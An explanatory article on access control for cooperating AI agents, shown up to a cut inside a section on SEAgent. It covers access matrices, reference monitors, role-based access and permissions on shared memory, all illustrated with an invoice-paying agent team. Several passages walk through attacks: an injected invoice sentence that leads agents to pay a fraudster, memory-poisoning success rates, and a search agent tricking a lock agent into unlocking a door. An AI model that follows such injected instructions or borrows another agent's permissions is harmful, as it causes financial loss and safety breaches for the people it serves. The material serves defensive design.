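# Read, write, gate and override permissions among cooperating AI agents

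## What is an access matrix, and how does it apply to a team of AI agents?

An access matrix is a table that records who may do what in a computer system. Each row stands for a party, such as a user or a program. Each column stands for something that needs protection, such as a file, and each cell lists what that row's party may do to that column's item. Security engineers have used these tables since the early 1970s, and can also use them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works toward a goal by calling tools.

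The need is greatest when several agents work together. Suppose a company has five agents that pay its invoices. The Researcher collects facts about suppliers, and the Memory keeper maintains the store of those facts. The Planner decides what to pay, the Checker examines each proposed payment, and the Payer sends the money. A human duty officer oversees them. Someone has to decide whether the Planner may edit the supplier records, whether the Checker may see how the Planner reached its decision, and who may stop a payment that the Checker has already approved. The company records these decisions in the access matrix.

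### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as having no side effects and no lasting state until developers build something around it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines an agent as having a language model, a set of tools and a memory module. Tools are functions that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox, writing a file or sending money. The memory holds notes that outlast a single task. Each agent also has its own working context, the text the model reads to produce its next step.

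These parts run in a loop. The surrounding software passes the working context to the model. If the model's output includes a request to call a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the working context and calls the model again. An agent therefore affects the outside world through its tool calls, and engineers can check those calls before they run. The check is necessary because, as Li and colleagues point out, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a file all reach the same model as text, and the model cannot tell them apart. This can lead to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text that reads like an order, such as a sentence in an invoice.

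Systems need protection because one user's malice or error can destroy or expose another's data, or use up the machine's capacity. Lampson remarked in *Protection* (1971) that a system could be complete without it if all its users were friendly and infallible. He added that the same reasons apply to programs, since isolating them from each other keeps a fault in one from spreading to the next. In a team of agents, such a fault might be a wrong bank account number that one agent records and four others then use.

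Agent software often has few such restrictions. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes a permission framework for agents, describes access as usually all or nothing, so that a user who wants an agent to add one calendar event must also let it read and change every existing event. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. Such systems miss a distinction that Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* between what an agent is able to invoke, which depends on the list of available tools, and what it is authorized to invoke.

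### Rows, columns and cells

Lampson's version of the matrix has a set of objects, a set of domains and a function *A*. Objects are the things to protect. A domain is anything that has its own set of powers, such as a user or a running program. In a team of AI agents, each agent would be a domain. The entry *A*[*i*, *j*] is the set of things that domain *i* may do to object *j*, and Lampson gives "read", "write" and "wakeup" as typical entries. If the entry is empty, the domain has no access to the object.

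The 1971 design treats domains as objects too, so they appear along the top of the table as well as down the side. This matters a good deal for agents because it lets the table record power over other parties as well as over files. A domain can hold "call" over another domain, or "control", which lets it remove permissions from the other's row. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, includes a matrix of the same kind in which some parties may "block", "stop" or "delete" others.

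Lampson also wrote rules for changing the table while the system runs. The owner of an object may add permissions to it for anyone. A domain that only holds a permission may pass it on only if the permission carries a "copy flag". Lampson argued that without the flag, nobody could stop a subordinate program that still has bugs from giving access away. He also proposed a "protected" mark, which keeps one owner from cancelling another owner's access, mainly so that a program under repair can't lock out the tool that repairs it. Similarly, a running AI agent could lock out a human who wants to inspect it.

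### Read, write, gate and override

Four permissions are enough to describe the invoice team. *Read* is permission to see the contents of something. *Write* is permission to create or change something, or to use it if it is a tool. *Gate* is permission to approve or refuse another party's action before it takes effect. *Override* is permission to set aside another party's decision or to act in its place.

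Read and write permissions each relate one party to one thing. Gate and override permissions also involve a second party, whose attempt is gated or whose decision is overridden, and no combination of reads and writes in a table can express that. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gives an example from banking. A teller who enters a deposit needs to read and write certain fields in the savings file and the transaction log. An accounting supervisor who corrects an error needs exactly the same access. The two would have identical rows in a table of reads and writes, even though their jobs are different.

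The Checker has a similar problem. With only read and write permissions on payment requests, it could alter the amount, which is more power than it needs, but it still couldn't hold a request back. An engineer can build a gate by adding an "approved" field that only the Checker can write to and having the payment tool reject any request in which the field is empty. The field is ordinary data, and the rule that payment depends on it makes it a gate. An override works similarly, through a "stopped" field that makes the payment tool reject a request even if it has been approved. "Gate" and "override" are each shorthand for a cell in the matrix plus a rule about which party's decision prevails.

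Gating happens before a request is approved, and overriding happens after. When the Checker refuses a request, it overrides nobody, because the request was only a proposal. The duty officer overrides the Checker by stopping a payment that the Checker has already approved.

The company's matrix could look like this (an illustration):

| Party | Shared memory | Planner's reasoning record | Payment requests | Safety rules | Payment tool |
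|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | write | – | – | – | – |
| Memory keeper | read, gate | – | – | – | – |
| Planner | read | read, write | write | read | – |
| Checker | read | read | read, gate | read | – |
| Payer | – | – | read (approved only) | – | write (use) |
| One duty officer | read | read | read | read | read, override (stop only) |
| Two duty officers together | read | read | read | read, write | read, override (stop only) |

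Shared memory is the store that several agents read from or write to, and the reasoning record is the plan that the Planner writes as it works. Reading the payment tool means seeing its log.

The empty cells matter as much as the full ones. The Planner can ask for a payment but cannot make one. The Checker cannot write requests, so instead of quietly fixing a bad one, it can only refuse it and leave the Planner to try again. The officer can use the override only to prevent a payment, and no row contains override in every column. Changing the safety rules takes two officers, an example of what security engineers call separation of duty.

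### Lists and tickets

Few systems store the matrix as a grid, because most cells in a large matrix are empty. Even in this small one, 13 of the 25 cells in the agents' rows are empty. Lampson described two more compact ways to store it.

An *access control list* stores the table by column. Each object carries a list of the parties that may use it and what each may do. The list for payment requests would name the Planner, the Checker, the Payer and the duty officers. A *capability* list stores the table by row, so each party carries its own permissions. The Payer would hold two capabilities, one for approved requests and one for the payment tool. Lampson wrote of a column here, which must be a slip, because the rows of his matrix are the domains. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented,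 proves the right to use the object it names.

The two forms hold the same information, but a list makes it easy to see who can reach the payment tool, while capabilities make it easy to see everything a given agent can reach, which the company will want to know if that agent is hijacked. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) note in *Role-Based Access Control Models* that Unix attaches permissions to files, so an administrator who wants to find everything a group of users may do generally has to search the entire file system. Some systems combine the two forms. For example, when a program opens a file, the system checks the list once and gives the program a capability for every later use.

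The system has to know who is making each request. Lampson illustrated this with a program numbered 6389 that sends another program the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, because the system puts the sender's number at the front, and the sender can't change it. Agents mostly exchange prose, and any agent could write "This is the Checker, request approved", so the recipient should disregard such a message unless the underlying software has attached the sender's identity.

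### The reference monitor

An access matrix specifies who may do what, but it doesn't enforce those permissions. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates this specification from the mechanism that enforces it, the *reference monitor*. Anderson's 1972 report set out the idea. Whenever a program tries to access data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against the list of permitted ones and allows or blocks it.

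Anderson required a working monitor to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise engineers have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two conditions. He found that Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet this standard. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, so the checks did not always apply. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test in full.

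Li and colleagues conclude that rules written into the prompt, a common way to control agents, meet none of Anderson's requirements. A line such as "never pay without approval" sits in the working context next to the text of the invoice, and its effect depends on how the model interprets both. The monitor therefore has to be a separate component outside the model.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) shows what such a component does. When a software-writing agent starts a tool, its control loop sends the monitor the tool's identity and the model output that led to the call. While the tool runs, the monitor allows or denies each attempt to open a file, reach the network or manage a process. A denied attempt fails with a permission error, as if the tool had never had the permission, and nothing the model writes can override the denial.

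Builders find "every time" the hardest requirement to meet. *Governed MCP* (2026), a single-author preprint, describes an operating system with a checkpoint for agents' tool calls. The paper's first version claimed that the checkpoint covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. The author later counted the paths inside the running system, found that the checkpoint covered only 43 of 59, and withdrew the claim. Claims of complete coverage deserve some suspicion when nobody has listed the paths.

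Even a monitor that checks every call can enforce only the rules someone has written down. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, explicitly warns that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. The language's core functions carry mathematical proofs, but these cover the checking, and people must still judge whether the matrix contains the right rules.

### Least privilege and roles

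The standard advice for filling in the cells is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reprints the passage with their reasons, which are that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer privileged programs that can interfere with one another. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's procedure for applying it is to identify the job, work out the smallest set of privileges that will do it, and confine the user to that set.

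This procedure is hard to begin with agents because their jobs are hard to define. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that a language model can carry out many different functions, so there is no fixed program whose needs can be listed, and often the only person available to set a policy is a user with no security training. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent chooses how to do its task. An agent asked for a report might process the records on the company's machine or send them to an outside service, and permission for one does not cover the other. Using a team of narrow agents makes the problem somewhat easier. The Payer needs two cells of the matrix, but nobody can say in advance what "an agent that handles finance" will need.

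Filling in the cells one agent at a time soon becomes unmanageable. For example, 60 agents and 40 protected things make 2,400 cells. If the agents do only five kinds of job, an administrator can fill in 200 cells, 40 for each job, and then assign each agent to a job. This is *role-based access control*, and a *role* is a named set of permissions for a job.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn formalized the idea by treating a role as a set of transactions, where a transaction is a procedure together with the data it touches, like the teller's deposit. A user can execute a transaction only if the user has an active role, the administrator has authorized the user for that role, and the transaction is authorized for the role. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so further limits can apply. For example, a trainee supervisor may have the supervisor's role and still be barred from part of it. Users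 also cannot pass permissions to others as they please, so a doctor who can prescribe medicine cannot give that power to a nurse.

Sandhu and colleagues extended this into the family of models that most later work builds on. The basic model has users, roles, permissions and *sessions*. One relation, *UA*, says which users belong to which roles, and another, *PA*, says which permissions belong to which roles. A session *s* belongs to a single user, who switches on some of his or her roles for its duration. What the session may do is the union of what those roles allow:

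permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, taken over every role *r* active in *s*.

Sessions support least privilege because a user with a powerful role can leave it switched off until a task requires it. For an agent, a natural choice of session is a single run on one invoice. The 1996 article focuses on human users but notes that the concept can extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". According to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, a version of the model became an American industry standard in 2004.

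Roles can also form a *hierarchy*, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a physician has all the permissions of a health-care provider and more. Inheritance saves work, but it can also combine permissions that were deliberately kept apart. Suppose the invoice company created a "finance lead" role above both Planner and Checker. The new role would inherit the right to write payment requests and the right to approve them, so its holder could approve its own requests. Sandhu and colleagues describe the same problem with a project supervisor role above both programmers and testers, and they leave each organization to decide whether to tolerate it. For organizations that want to prevent it, they propose private roles, whose permissions senior roles do not inherit.

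They also separated the power to change roles and assignments from ordinary permissions and reserved it for administrative roles. Agent teams need the same separation, because a party that can edit the matrix can give itself any permission in it.

Roles have two limits that matter for the invoice team. First, people disagree about whether roles fixed in advance suit agents that improvise their steps. Second, the basic model does not control the order of events, as Sandhu and colleagues state. Their example is a purchase requisition that must go through several steps before anyone issues an order. The company's matrix gives the Checker a gate and the Payer a tool, but it does not ensure that the approval comes before the payment. In practice, the reference monitor enforces that order with rules that take account of what has already happened.

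### One invoice, start to finish

Suppose a paper supplier bills the company €4,200. The Researcher opens the invoice in a mailbox that the table doesn't cover and proposes an entry for shared memory with the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The monitor checks the table. The Researcher's cell contains "write", but the column also has a gate, so the monitor holds the entry. The Memory keeper compares the bank account with the one on file and approves the entry.

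The Planner reads the new entry and the safety rules, one of which caps each payment at €10,000. It writes its reasons to the reasoning record, then writes a payment request. If it tried to call the payment tool directly, the monitor would find an empty cell and return an error.

The Checker then reads the request, the Planner's reasons, the supplier's entry and the rules. Everything agrees, so it approves the request, which only then becomes visible to the Payer. When the Payer calls the payment tool, the monitor should compare the amount and account in the call with those in the approved request. Otherwise, the Payer could make a different payment from the one the Checker approved. The duty officer can stop the payment until the money leaves, but cannot increase or redirect it, or revive a request that the Checker has refused.

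Suppose a fraudster adds one sentence to the same invoice, saying that the supplier has changed banks, with instructions to update the account number and pay today. The Researcher follows the instructions and proposes the new number for shared memory. The matrix still prevents the fraud at this point, because the hijacked agent has no access to the payment tool and the false entry is waiting at the gate. But if the Memory keeper approves the entry, the Planner copies the number into a request, the Checker finds that it matches shared memory, and the Payer sends €4,200 to the fraudster. The monitor has correctly enforced the matrix throughout. *Agenra* describes the same failure in a directory that returns a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up. To catch the fraud, the Checker would have needed a second source for the account number, which the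 table does not give it.

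## Who should be allowed to read and write the agents' shared memory?

In the invoice fraud, the Researcher only wrote down a wrong account number. The loss came later, when three other agents relied on it. An agent with permission to write to shared memory can therefore influence every agent that later reads what it wrote.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, gives other examples of this delay. A months-old summary can override fresh evidence because a search ranks it higher, and a stored password can keep working long after the user meant it to expire. Filtering the current prompt prevents neither problem, because the summary and the password are already in memory.

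Agents also write new memories from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual loop. When messages arrive, the memory software looks up related entries and passes both to a language model, which writes new facts or summaries. The software later retrieves these too, and the model writes more from them. In one test run, a model produced 967 such entries from 2,795 turns of conversation. If one of them paraphrases a false account number, the store may have no record of which invoice it came from.

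Security researchers call the deliberate planting of harmful entries *memory poisoning*. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) combined the stages of such an attack, from storing the entry to acting on it, into a single success rate. For later requests closely related to the entry's subject, the rate ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% in tests of model behavior and from 3.0% to 66.0% in tests of agents' actions. For distant requests, it never exceeded 5.0%. Retrieval explains much of the gap. In the action tests, the poisoned entry was retrieved for 94% to 98% of the related requests but only 13% to 18% of the distant ones. Spot checks of agents' ordinary work would probably miss such an entry, because it mostly affects requests related to its subject.

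*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that entries arriving through another agent or a tool's output did more damage than entries from the user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found that the one that automatically loads its memory at the start of every session was much easier to poison. It concludes that writing and retrieving freely helps agents with long tasks but also makes them easier to attack. This is a good reason to grant write permission sparingly.

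### Search by similarity ignores who is asking

A store soon holds too much text for an agent's working context, so the memory software selects a few entries that are similar to the query. It usually turns each entry and the query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. This calculation doesn't depend on who is asking. If the Researcher could search the store while answering a paper supplier, a search for "price per ton of paper" might return a rival supplier's confidential quote.

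*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested memory search on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people. Each fact's audience was the participants present when it came up, and a fact was forbidden if anyone now present was outside that audience. Plain search put at least one forbidden fact into 82% of the contexts it assembled. When the software checked each fact's audience first, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden fact. The 82% is not an estimate for real companies, because the generator deliberately added similar facts about other people, and the search ranked entries by matching words rather than by meaning.

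With the check, the search also found more of the relevant facts that the asker was allowed to see, 97% on average instead of 67%, because forbidden facts no longer took up places among the top five results. Ranking 20 entries and then dropping the forbidden ones worked equally well here, but only because there were never enough forbidden facts to fill the 20 places.

Liu points out that redacting a forbidden fact from an answer cannot undo the exposure, since the model has already read it. A test that grades only answers can also miss the exposure, because a model may answer properly with a forbidden fact in its context. The reference monitor therefore has to control the search itself. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, also changes the default by keeping each agent's memory private until someone explicitly shares it.

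### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

An access matrix controls each access separately. It can keep the Researcher out of the supplier records, but the Planner is allowed to read those records and could copy a bank account number into a file that the Researcher reads. In the 1970s, security researchers addressed this by assigning a level to every party and object and restricting which way information may move between levels.

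D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organization, wrote the best-known rules for secrecy. A party may read only at or below its own level ("no reading up") and write only at or above it ("no writing down"). The ban on writing down applies to a party however high its level, because it may be careless or may be running a program that someone else has tampered with. Only parties specifically designated as trusted are exempt from the ban. For party *s*, object *o* and secrecy level *S*:

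- *s* may read *o* only if *S*(*s*) ≥ *S*(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if *S*(*s*) ≤ *S*(*o*)

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, turned the rules round in 1977 to protect integrity, which means protection against improper changes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) restates them: a party may not read data below its own integrity level unless it drops to that level, and it may not write above its level. In the strict version, which has no such drop, and with *I* for the integrity level:

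- *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*o*)

Suppose the invoice company uses two levels, low and high, for both secrecy and integrity. The Researcher is low on both because it deals with outsiders. The supplier records, the Planner and the Checker are high on both.

| What an agent tries to do | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
|---|---|---|
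| Researcher writes an invoice's details into the supplier records | allowed | forbidden |
| Researcher reads the supplier records | forbidden | allowed |
| Planner reads the Researcher's raw notes | allowed | forbidden |
| Planner writes the Researcher a request for a missing invoice | forbidden | allowed |

The two sets of rules conflict on every line. Secrecy and integrity levels always match here, so both sets hold only when *s* and *o* are at the same level. The Researcher therefore cannot exchange anything with the rest of the team. Separate levels for secrecy and integrity help in some cases, such as a published price list, which needs little secrecy and a lot of integrity. But to pay any invoice, the team needs facts from outside to reach the supplier records, and Biba's rules still forbid that.

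Working systems therefore need parties that may make exceptions. In the company's matrix, the Researcher may write to shared memory but not read it, as the secrecy rules require. The Memory keeper's gate is the exception to the integrity rules, because the keeper's approval turns an unverified entry into a verified one. Its mistake in the fraud mattered so much because, once it had approved the false account number, the Planner and the Checker were entitled to rely on that number. The secrecy rules need a similar exception for the Planner's request. In Liu's design, somebody with authority can release one item to one audience, and the release does not cover anything an agent later writes from that item.

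Language models make the levels hard to maintain, because anything in the working context may affect the output. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory design for agents, gives a new entry the lowest authority of all the inputs used to produce it, and only the owner can raise that authority. This is a version of Biba's policy in which a party that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted. It is safe but restrictive, because a Planner that reads one unverified email would lose the right to write payment requests. *AgentKernel* reduces the restriction by labelling individual memory items, so one bad item does not taint the whole session.

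### Permissions that follow an entry's origin

Levels are coarse, and companies often have several users with different permissions. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding who may read a memory entry based on its origin. The system keeps one list of which users may call which agents and another of which agents may use which resources, such as a database or a mailbox. Both lists can change at any time. Each entry carries a permanent record of when it arose, for which user, which agents contributed and which resources they used.

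Entries live in one of two tiers. Only the user whose work produced a private entry can see it, while a shared entry can help other users. Let *A*(*m*) be the agents that contributed to entry *m*, and *R*(*m*) the resources they used. At time *t*, user *u* may call the agents *A*(*u*, *t*), and agent *a* may use the resources *R*(*a*, *t*). When *a* works for *u*, it may read *m* only if

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*).

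An agent may read a shared memory entry only if the user is allowed to call every agent that contributed to it and the reading agent is allowed to use every resource used to create it. Otherwise, an agent barred from a database could read its contents in the notes of an agent that has access.

In the invoice team, the rule would prevent the Planner from reading any of the Researcher's entries, because they come from the mailbox, which the Planner cannot open. The company could give the Planner access to the mailbox, but that would expose the Planner to the injected text that the division of labor keeps away from it. Alternatively, the company could treat an approved entry as a new item that originates with the Memory keeper. This is the same kind of exception that Biba's rules needed, and the company has to make it just as deliberately.

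In this system, a write policy determines what to keep and in which tier, and can redact names or block certain content. A separate read policy can limit or rewrite what agents retrieve. In the experiments, the language model GPT-4o transformed entries before the system stored them, and the read policy returned permitted entries unchanged. The origin rule only compares sets, but redaction depends on a model's judgment, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that models can occasionally breach policy.

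They ran three experiments:

- Five users with full access put questions about 609 news articles to six specialist agents. Accuracy averaged above 90%. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory cut the number of calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories.
- Four users with different business roles worked through 200 invented projects, and only one of them could call all four agents. Sharing again reduced the number of calls. The questions had no agreed answers, so nobody measured accuracy.
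- Five users asked 100 science questions repeatedly while the researchers first added permissions and then took them away. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed at the time.

The experiments are decent evidence that sharing memory under permissions saves work. They are weaker evidence that permissions keep information secret, because none of them included an attacker, and the last one recorded which agents and resources people used rather than whether forbidden facts reached an answer.

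### Who approves a new entry

An origin record helps a reader judge an entry, but somebody still has to decide whether the entry is fit for use. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for document stores that agents read, requires a reviewer to make that decision. A new version starts as a draft that agents cannot see, and only a reviewer other than its author may publish it, even if the author has the highest role in the system. The software enforces this separation of duty when a document's status changes, so a user cannot get round it with a modified client.

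The rule applies only in "governed" mode. The default is "ungoverned" mode, in which every new document becomes available to agents immediately. That suits someone working alone, but a company that never changes the setting gets no second check.

The invoice company already follows the rule, since the Researcher writes entries and the Memory keeper can only approve or refuse them. If the company asked the Memory keeper to merge old entries into summaries, the keeper would need write permission and could approve its own work, so another agent, perhaps the Checker, would have to approve the summaries.

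Review by a second party does not guarantee that an entry is correct. Sulpovar and colleagues state that their design does not cover attacks by a reviewer who approves misinformation or by someone who impersonates an authorized party. Their experiments concern outdated documents and repeatable searches, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would catch a planted falsehood.

### Tests of a live memory service

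*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of permissions in MemClaw, a memory service in live use. Its authors include MemClaw's makers, who also built the test program, and they list this as a limitation. They published the test logs and reported their unflattering results prominently.

The design behind MemClaw has four visibility scopes. An entry can be visible to one agent, to a team of agents, to a customer's whole account, or only under an explicit policy. Each agent also has a place on a four-step trust ladder:

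| Trust level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | read only |
| 1 | write within the agent's own team |
| 2 | read other teams' entries |
| 3 | write to other teams' entries |

A ladder is easy to manage, but it bundles permissions that an access matrix can keep separate. No level on this ladder fits the invoice company's Researcher, which may write to shared memory but not read it. Margalit and colleagues also object that moving an entry from one agent to another requires level 3 even when both are on the same team, although sharing with a teammate is routine.

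The leakage test used four teams of six agents. One agent in each team wrote two secrets, one for its team and one for itself. All 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets, a total of 192 probes. Of these, 28 were supposed to succeed, because all six members of a team may see its team secret and only the writer may see a private one. The other 164 were supposed to fail.

Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases, or 44%, even though it filtered by the agent's team. It missed the secret in 4 of the 28 permitted cases. Only 20 of the forbidden cases involved teammates looking for a private secret, so at least 52 of the leaks crossed a team boundary. But a separate test of how entries spread made 80 searches from outside the writer's team and found no leaks. Margalit and colleagues do not reconcile the two results, so the 44% is better read as proof that the filter could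 fail than as a stable rate.

An agent that knows an entry's identifier can also fetch it directly, without searching. All 164 forbidden fetches succeeded, but the test program had used a key for the whole customer account, which is allowed to read everything in it. The researchers therefore tried a handful of fetches with keys belonging to single agents. An agent at trust level 1 fetched an entry from another team, which should have required level 2. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for direct fetches checked only the customer account. This violates Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access, since direct fetches bypassed the existing scope rules.

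The service's engineers fixed the path the next day. In a re-test, level 1 agents obtained none of the 36 entries they tried to get from other teams, while level 2 agents obtained all 36, as the ladder allows. With only 36 level 1 attempts, the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. Refused agents now get a "not found" message, so they don't learn that the entry exists. The paper reports no re-test of the leaks through search.

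Another fault came from the order of two checks. MemClaw rejects a new entry if it closely resembles an existing one. Only after saving an entry does it look for contradictions and mark the older entry as outdated. But "the supplier's account ends in 12" and "the supplier's account ends in 87" are nearly identical sentences, so the duplicate filter can reject a correction before the contradiction check runs. In a test of 400 attempted writes in contradicting pairs, the filter rejected 206. MemClaw correctly resolved the contradiction in all 90 pairs where both entries were saved. Repetitive wording in the test material probably explains some of the rejections, but if the fraudster's account number was saved first, the filter could still keep the invoice company's agents from saving the real one.

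The origin records did better. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four entries, each citing the one before, and the service later returned every chain complete and with the right writers. But the test program supplied the citations, so the result does not cover agents that fail to cite their sources.

### Taking access back

Suppose the company decides that the Planner should no longer see one supplier's records. Deleting the permission from the matrix blocks future reads, but it doesn't remove the text already in the Planner's working context or the notes the Planner has written from those records. The company can clear the context by ending the Planner's current run. The notes are harder to deal with because they are separate entries with their own permissions.

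Rezazadeh and colleagues' system checks each entry's origin record against current permissions whenever an agent reads, so an agent that loses access to a resource can no longer read entries derived from it. This works for a summary only if its origin record lists everything its sources drew on.

Liu sets explicit rules for such cases. An agent may read a summary only if it may read every source. If the Planner and the Checker may both read a note on prices, but only the Checker may read a note on a fraud inquiry, then only the Checker may read a summary of the two. The software can also write a separate summary for each audience, and it does not create a summary if it cannot identify all the sources. When somebody revokes a source, everything derived from it becomes unreadable from the next model call. The drawback is that fewer agents may read a summary when it covers more sources.

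Sometimes the company needs to withdraw the entry itself, for example when a new payment rule replaces an old one. Many memory systems keep the old entry and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history for auditors. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five such systems honored the mark, and none did so in every case. Some never recorded that the new rule had replaced the old one. One recorded it but hid the mark from the application. Others made the mark visible but still returned the old rule.

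The researchers tested how two set-ups of that last kind affected agents' decisions, using Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with its usual filter switched off. Both returned the revoked rule every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the text didn't show which rule was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the model read anything reduced it to zero. The scenarios were artificial, but the comparison supports putting the check in the memory software rather than in the prompt.

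*Forget the Lineage* notes that deleting a message leaves behind the memories a model wrote from it, and that old text can survive in unused parts of the database, in search indexes and in backups. One version of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, infers that engineers must check copies, summaries and derived rules separately, and treats everything that came from an entry as needing repair. In the fraud, engineers would have to find the original entry and also the payment requests and supplier summaries that contain the false number.

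Restoring a saved state can also undo a revocation. If engineers return an agent to last week's version after a crash, its memory may again contain entries withdrawn yesterday. *ClawMMU* is designed to keep revocations in force after a restore, which requires a record of them outside the saved state.

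## How can permissions govern what an agent reasons from, and who reads its reasoning?

Besides text from shared memory, an agent's working context also includes messages from other agents, tool results and the contents of files. A company that has decided who may use the shared memory still has to decide who may influence an agent's reasoning and who may inspect that reasoning.

"Access to an agent's reasoning" can mean three permissions. The first is to supply text to the working context the agent reasons from. The second is to read its reasoning record, which shows what it plans and why, without changing the plan. The third is to change the plan, which determines what the agent does next. The invoice company's matrix lets the Checker read the Planner's reasoning record and lets only the Planner write to it. The matrix has no column for the Planner's working context, even though the Researcher's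 entries reach that context with every invoice.

In an office, giving a colleague facts is a much weaker power than rewriting her plan. Prompt injection removes this difference between agents, because if the Planner follows an instruction hidden among the facts, whoever supplied the text has in effect changed the plan.

### How a message borrows another agent's permissions

Agent software delivers a message by adding it to the recipient's working context. Permission to send an agent a message is therefore permission to write to that context, even if the matrix lists it under another name. This is dangerous when the recipient can do things the sender cannot.

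Ji, Wu and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a smart lock in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. A user installs a web search agent from an outside source on a system where another agent controls the door lock. The search agent has no access to the lock, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask for the door to be unlocked before each search. The lock agent then unlocks the door. An honest search agent could cause the same result after reading a web page that contains the instruction. The attack worked both when agents broadcast messages to the whole team and when they messaged each other directly.

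The lock agent is a *confused deputy*, a party with legitimate permissions that is led to misuse them by someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a runnable form, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing information.

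Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used its own authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files, and blocking writes to the whole directory would have stopped users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, and then found that some programs needed more than two.

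He proposed using capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that can store a matrix by row. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which would both identify the file and permit the compiler to write to it. A user with no access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Similarly, if the lock agent could open the door only with a capability that came with the request, the search agent's message would not have opened it.

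Capabilities help less when an agent needs permissions of its own. The Payer has to hold the payment tool permanently, and in the invoice fraud it used the tool exactly as the approved request specified. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks like this one, and relates the definition to information-flow integrity. Biba's rules protect that integrity by keeping untrusted data from influencing trusted things. Several agent systems take this approach and track the source of each influence on an action.

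### SEAgent: a record of who has influenced whom

Ji and colleagues built one such system, SEAgent. It treats any tool call or message as an escalation if it falls outside the smallest set of actions the user's request needs. Nobody can list that set in advance, so SEAgent looks for suspicious routes of influence instead.

Before the agents start work, someone labels them, their tools and their databases. Each agent is labeled "trusted" or, if nobody has verified it, "unfiltered". A database has one of the same two labels, plus another for whether it holds personal data. A tool has five labels: what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its results are trustworthy; and whether they include personal data. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

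While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of influence among the user, agents, databases and tools. The graph starts with an arrow from the user to the first agent. A message adds an arrow from sender to recipient, a database search adds one from the database to the agent, and a tool call adds one from the agent to the tool. If the tool returns a result, another arrow leads back to the agent.

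Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. Each policy describes a path and says whether to deny the call, allow it or ask the user. The researchers used these, all of which deny the call:

| What lies upstream | What SEAgent refuses |
|---|---|
| A tool that returns unfiltered text from outside | Writing or executing with a tool of moderate or high sensitivity |
| A tool that returns highly sensitive personal data | Sending an email |
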